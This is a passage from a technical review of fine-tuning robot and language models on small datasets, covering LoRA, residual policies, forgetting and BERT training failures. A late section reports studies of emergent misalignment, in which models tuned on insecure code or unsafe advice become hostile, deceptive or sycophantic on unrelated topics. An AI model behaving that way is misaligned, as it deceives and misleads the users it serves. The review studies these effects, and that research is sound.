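The same comparison suggests that low rank is not LoRA's main problem. Nine other low-rank methods with about the same number of trainable weights all beat ordinary LoRA on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. One of them, rsLoRA, differs from ordinary LoRA mainly in how it scales the update, and it raised the success rate on LIBERO from 90.0% to 94.8%.

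Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actions as Language* that LoRA protects a vision-language model's existing abilities only if the robot data resembles the model's pretraining data. They therefore rewrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, like "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". They then trained Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, through adapters on all its linear layers. The model kept over 85% of its performance on questions about images.

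A control experiment casts doubt on part of the explanation. Hancock and colleagues trained a second version on the same data, but replaced the digits in the movements with the ten text symbols that the model was least likely to use. If unfamiliar data caused the forgetting, this version should have forgotten more. In the scores that Jiang and colleagues list, the two versions each average about 58% on the same eight tests, compared with 63% for the original Gemma, so LoRA itself seems to have preserved the knowledge. Hancock and colleagues report a separate benefit of text actions, which is that they made the robot easier to train.

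### Correcting a frozen policy's actions

An added network can also leave the model's inner workings untouched and adjust only its output. A residual policy looks at the state and adds a correction to the action that the frozen policy, called the base policy, has chosen. In *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024), the robot performs

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \alpha\tanh(u)$$

The new network produces u, and the tanh function squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Each number in the action can therefore differ from the base policy's choice by at most α. If the correction is zero, the robot takes the base policy's action.

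A new network learns the correction by reinforcement learning, with a reward only when the robot completes the task, so the bound on the correction's size matters. In one task, the robot must push a peg into a hole with three millimetres to spare. The network's corrections are random at first, and if they are large, the peg never goes in and the network has no reward to learn from. Small corrections let the base policy succeed some of the time. As a second safeguard, Yuan and colleagues apply the correction at only a few steps at first, then gradually increase the share to all of them.

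The bound also limits what the robot can learn. If the base policy moves the hand left at 0.5 and the hand should move right at 0.5, a correction that can change that by at most 0.2 isn't enough. Yuan and colleagues found that a bound that was too small could lower final performance, and one that was too large slowed learning. For stacking cubes, bounds from 0.03 to 0.1 eventually worked about equally well.

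Even when each correction is bounded, corrections can add up over many steps. For example, 200 corrections of 0.03 in the same direction total 6, as much as six full actions of size 1. A residual policy can therefore still lead the robot into states where the base policy is unreliable.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight simulated tasks. In four of them, a base policy trained on 25 human demonstrations per task controlled a robot hand. One kind of base policy opened a door in 78% of attempts, turned a pen in 65%, hammered a nail in 23% and moved a ball in 20%. Adding the correction raised success on all four tasks to nearly 100%. The other four tasks had 1,000 demonstrations each, and success on them rose to a similar level. An ordinary residual policy, which lacks the bound and the gradual start, did poorly on top of this base policy.

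Tuning the base policy by reinforcement learning mostly failed. Two methods improved it on a few of the robot-hand tasks, but neither worked on the other four. Yuan and colleagues tuned the base policies through LoRA to save computation, so these failures are weaker evidence against full tuning. They also suspect that the trouble came from the network that estimates future reward, which started with random weights and gave the policy a poor training signal.

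*Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction network to a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA). At each step, the network looks up a similar moment from a stored earlier attempt and adjusts the VLA's action so that the next camera image should resemble the one that followed in that attempt. Training penalises large corrections instead of limiting them with a tuned bound. After training, no weights change, and the robot improves only by storing more successful attempts.

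| Method | Changes the VLA's weights? | OpenVLA on LIBERO (%) | GO-1 on a real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | – | 76.5 | 25.8 |
| Copy the action from the closest memory | No | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| Correction without memory | No | 79.2 | 31.2 |
| Tuning with retrieved memories (R2A) | Yes | 81.6 | 39.5 |
| Tuning while the robot is in use (GC-TTT) | Yes | 77.4 | 26.2 |
| Dejavu | No | 87.0 | 70.2 |

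Dejavu beat both methods that changed the VLA. Most of its gain came from the memory and the reward based on it, rather than from freezing the VLA. A correction without memory improved OpenVLA by only 2.7 points, less than R2A did. With VLAs that already succeeded about 95% of the time on LIBERO, Dejavu added only two points.

Both systems needed practice with feedback. With only three recordings and no practice, a robot could still use supervised training to fit a correction that predicts the difference between the demonstrated action and the base policy's action. The correction could memorise three demonstrations as easily as any other network. The bound would limit the error in each action, but neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this case.

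### How the methods compare with little data

| Method | Trainable share | Protection of old behaviour | Capacity for new behaviour | Evidence with under 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 100% | None | Highest | Kim and colleagues, 3 demonstrations: mixed and doubtful. Yadav and colleagues, about 45: learned the task, lost older ones |
| Top-level policy only | The top-level policy | Keeps the decoder's movements | New choices and orders of existing skills | Kim and colleagues, 3 demonstrations: sometimes better than full tuning |
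| One block (surgical) | One block or layer | Keeps the other layers, not the overall behaviour | High if the block is the right one, otherwise very low | Images only: Lee and colleagues, 10 to 62 pictures. Missing for robots |
| MAPS | 100%, with unequal pull | Partial, strongest for vision | High | Missing: 600 demonstrations for four tasks on the real robot |
| LoRA | 0.8% of the example layer | Exact at the start, and recoverable by removing the adapter | Changes of low rank | Jiang and colleagues, 70 demonstrations per task: no clear difference from full tuning |
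| VLA-GSE | 2.5% of the model, including the action head | Approximate at the start | Higher than LoRA in practice | Jiang and colleagues, 70 per task: 17 points above full tuning |
| Residual policy | A small added network, none of the base | Each action stays within α of the old one | Small corrections | Yuan and colleagues, 25 demonstrations plus long practice. Missing for demonstrations alone |

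The last column has almost no robot entries between three and 45 demonstrations. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of layers can matter a great deal when tuning on 62 satellite pictures, but a classifier never has to recover from its own mistakes. Jiang and colleagues used 70 demonstrations and tested a robot acting on its own. The design of the adapter mattered more in that test than whether most of the model was frozen.

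## Do language models break in the same way?

Fine-tuned language models forget old abilities much as robot models do, and around 2020 their training on small datasets often failed outright. Overfitting was a smaller problem in those tests. Many of them could not involve covariate shift, because the model only had to output a single label. Narrow training can also change a language model's behaviour on topics absent from the training data, an effect the robot experiments did not look for. Nearly all this evidence comes from datasets of a thousand examples or more, so even the "small" ones are much larger than a set of three demonstrations.

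### When training on small datasets failed

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to predict words hidden from a sentence. To adapt it to a task such as judging grammar, researchers replace its output layer with a new one and train all the weights. With the larger, 24-layer version and fewer than about 10,000 examples, this fine-tuning could work with one random seed and fail with another.

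Mosbach and colleagues traced most of these failures to runs that were too short. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained BERT on each one with 25 random seeds. The usual three passes through the data take about 190 steps for 1,000 examples, compared with about 19,600 for the full version of the largest dataset. When the small datasets got as many steps as the full ones, only one of the 75 runs failed. Having fewer examples still made these models less accurate than models trained on all the data, but it didn't make training fail.

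In one failed run, the gradient nearly vanished in the lower layers, while the top layers kept changing without learning the task. Failed models also got much worse at predicting hidden words. Resetting about ten of the top layers to their pretrained values often restored that ability, so the forgetting was probably a result of the failed training, not its cause.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced many of the failures to a step missing from BERT's optimiser. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square. Leaving out a tiny constant, it updates the weights by

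$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}}$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the two divisions by 1 − βᵗ correct for this. BERT's original code left these divisions out, and popular software libraries copied the omission. With the usual values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m loses this bias within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. Without the correction, the update is 3.2 times too large at step 1, 6.5 times at step 10, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000, so a run on a small dataset ended long before the error faded.

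On RTE, the dataset of sentence pairs, 48% of the uncorrected runs finished below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread across 50 seeds.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two more changes with the corrected optimiser. They trained for longer, and they reset between one and six of BERT's top layers to random values before tuning. The table gives average test scores over 20 seeds, with 1,000 training examples per task.

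| Task | Three passes | Three passes, top layers reset | Longer training | Longer training, top layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence support another?) | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

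Some of BERT's pretrained layers were evidently a worse starting point than random weights. The top layers may have become too specialised in predicting hidden words. Longer training removed most of this disadvantage, which suggests that three passes through the data were too few.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend a similar fix, with a small learning rate, the corrected optimiser and 20 passes over the training data instead of three. This raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%. On CoLA, it cut the standard deviation across seeds from 25.6 points to 1.8. The robot policies that fitted Cowling's demonstrations most closely performed worst, but the language models' accuracy on new examples did not fall even when their training loss was as low as 0.00001.

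The BERT results also show that comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline can mislead. Earlier work had reported that pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values made training more stable. Zhang and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from this once they used the corrected optimiser. The method had probably been compensating for updates that were too large. The baseline in the comparison by Kim and colleagues may also have been poorly tuned.

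### How far the answers move

Forgetting has proved harder to fix. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The best one compares the tuned model π with the original π₀ on inputs x from the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the average KL divergence between the two models' answers. It needs no data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a large language model could once do.

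The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a model with three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each subject, they trained dozens of versions with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, varying settings such as the learning rate. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. Using larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, did not remove the trade-off between learning and forgetting when they were trained on the chemistry questions with supervised learning.

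To test the measure with many more runs, the researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34–58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52–55%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

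Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because the model trains on its own answers. Suppose any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and the network gives "4" a probability of 30%, "8" a probability of 10%, and odd labels the remaining 60%. Rewarding correct answers raises "4" and "8" in proportion, ideally to 75% and 25%. A supervised dataset might instead label every even digit "8", which pushes the probability of that answer to 100%. Both networks are now always right, but the divergence of the new answers from the old is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 with reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 with supervised training.

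Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rescaling the correct answers in this way gives the closest possible distribution to the original. They extend the result to full training under assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet. They also measure the divergence from new to old in the proof, but from old to new in their formula, though the new-to-old version predicted forgetting in the small network almost as well (R² = 0.93).

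Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model is trained on than on the training algorithm. A network trained by supervised learning on the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. A language model trained only on its own correct answers, without a penalty for wrong ones, kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning.

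They also tuned OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved the old skill better than supervised tuning did. The supervised version learned from about 1,000 recordings, so the test does not show what happens with three recordings.

If the measure holds more widely, the share of weights an engineer freezes matters less than how far the remaining weights can change the model's output. That would help explain why LoRA did not stop a VLA from forgetting when it learned from demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why a large change on the new task should damage performance on old tasks.

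### Forgotten or only out of reach?

A model that fails an old test may still have the knowledge to pass it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied this with facts about invented people, so they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

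Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on these held-out questions was close to 100% at step 150 and 96% at the end of training. The retraining had not included the answers to them, so the facts must have survived. The researchers conclude that the model had mostly lost the ability to apply what it knew to the task, and they call this spurious forgetting.

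They compared several ways to prevent it:

| Method | Old questions, accuracy (%) | New questions, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights (EWC) | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Seven layers nearest the input frozen, with early stopping | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| 50% of the old data mixed in | 80.6 | 99.9 |

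Freezing helped a lot, but old data helped much more. Freezing too many layers could also hinder learning. When Zheng and colleagues taught another model ten batches of new facts, it answered correctly 62.5% of the time with nothing frozen. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised this to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues showed that hidden facts can come back without further training on the old data. They trained a model on two groups of invented people whose answers came from separate lists, so that, for example, the two groups never shared a home town. They then taught it about new people whose answers came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly.

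Their explanation starts from what the facts have in common. "The home town of" appears in many questions, so the model's internal representations of those questions overlap. If α is the size of the overlap, then training on the new facts moves the representation h of every old fact by roughly

$$\dot h = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Every old fact moves in the same direction, towards the second list of answers. The differences between the old facts survive, but the wrong list now wins. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less room for the details that identify each person. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, the shift gets in its way, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up, and these do cause lasting loss.

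Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about one billion weights. They removed the largest component of the change that tuning made to each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size did nothing. But continued training brought the old facts back only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, the common shift kept helping the model guess, so training never reversed it.

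A similar distinction may apply to robots, since π0 relearned forgotten tasks in a fraction of the original training time. However, both language-model studies concern recall of facts.

### Can a model have too much pretraining?

How long a model was pretrained also affects how much tuning damages it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The untuned model improved throughout. But after tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored about 3% lower on instruction-following and 2% lower on a reasoning test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the researchers chose the best learning rate for each version separately.

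They then trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. A lower rate could limit the damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Pretraining learns its features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ², but it also gives noise of size γ another way to do harm. In a network with d inputs, the error after adding noise changes by at least

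$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

With d = 50 and γ = 0.1, the threshold 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 3 removes an error of 9 and adds about 3 through noise, so the total error falls by about 6. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 removes only 0.25 and adds 0.5, which raises the noisy network's total error by 0.25.

This doesn't mean that engineers should generally pretrain less. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a model with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. In robotics, Yadav and colleagues found that more pretraining data made their merged models work better in changed settings, but their largest dataset was tiny compared with trillions of tokens.

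### Behaviour that spreads beyond the training topic

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model began to give hostile and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from forgetting because the model can stay capable while its behaviour changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the training topic and is more than a loss of ability. Zheng and colleagues note that small tuning sets can also weaken a model's safety training.

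Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the influence of the code's content from that of tuning in general. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect with both random seeds. All the open models were trained with LoRA, so the effect can occur even when few weights are trained.

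The unwanted behaviour usually appeared late. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before it appeared. In the earliest case, it appeared some time after step 8, by which point the model had seen 1,024 examples. Training on fewer examples may not be safe, because a run on a much smaller dataset would repeat the same ones many times.

The number of examples may not be enough to predict how misaligned a tuned model becomes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the harmful examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that a tuned model behaved worse on test questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data, with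 an average correlation of −0.73 between bad behavior and distance.

Researchers disagree about whether better training settings can prevent the spread. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly reduced the spread at a similar or lower training loss. Both can be right if stopping early leaves the training loss slightly higher but preserves most of the measured coding skill.

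In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared tuning the whole model with tuning only part of it. They trained five models with between 7 and 14 billion weights to give unsafe medical or sports advice, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on that topic (p_in) and on others, such as home repairs (p_out). Across many training settings, the two rates followed

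$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope b measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) mostly moved models along the same line, where the behaviour spreads less only because the model has learned it less. LoRA changed the slope very little.

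The slope did depend on which layers were trained. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were. If a were zero in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 74% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second. For all ten pairs of topics, training only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B gave a lower slope than tuning the whole model.

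Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, was an exception because it spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. They don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice, and the same pattern did not appear when they steered the model's activations directly.

### What carries over to robots

Freezing the layers nearest the input reduced forgetting of the invented biographies and the spread of unsafe advice, while BERT benefited from new layers near the output. Tuning only the top-level policy of a skill hierarchy instead freezes the part nearest the output. So the language results support partial tuning in general, but not the split that Kim and colleagues used. A language model's last layers also serve a different function from a skill decoder.

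Mixing in old data and training on the model's own behaviour can help both robot models and language models. But a robot can break something when it tries new actions, while a language model can generate thousands of practice answers at little risk.

The role of covariate shift is harder to compare. BERT's failures show that full tuning can go badly wrong without covariate shift. Models that write whole answers base each word on the ones they have already written, so a wrong step early in a calculation can spoil the rest. But because they choose from a fixed vocabulary, they avoid the small errors that come with continuous actions. They also start afresh with each new question, while a robot that drops a kettle has to continue with the kettle on the floor.

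A language model that edits files or runs commands is closer to a robot, because its mistakes change what it reads next. Tests that score one answer at a time would miss that effect. To measure it, researchers would need to run fully and partly tuned versions of the same model on whole tasks and record where each first went wrong and whether it recovered.
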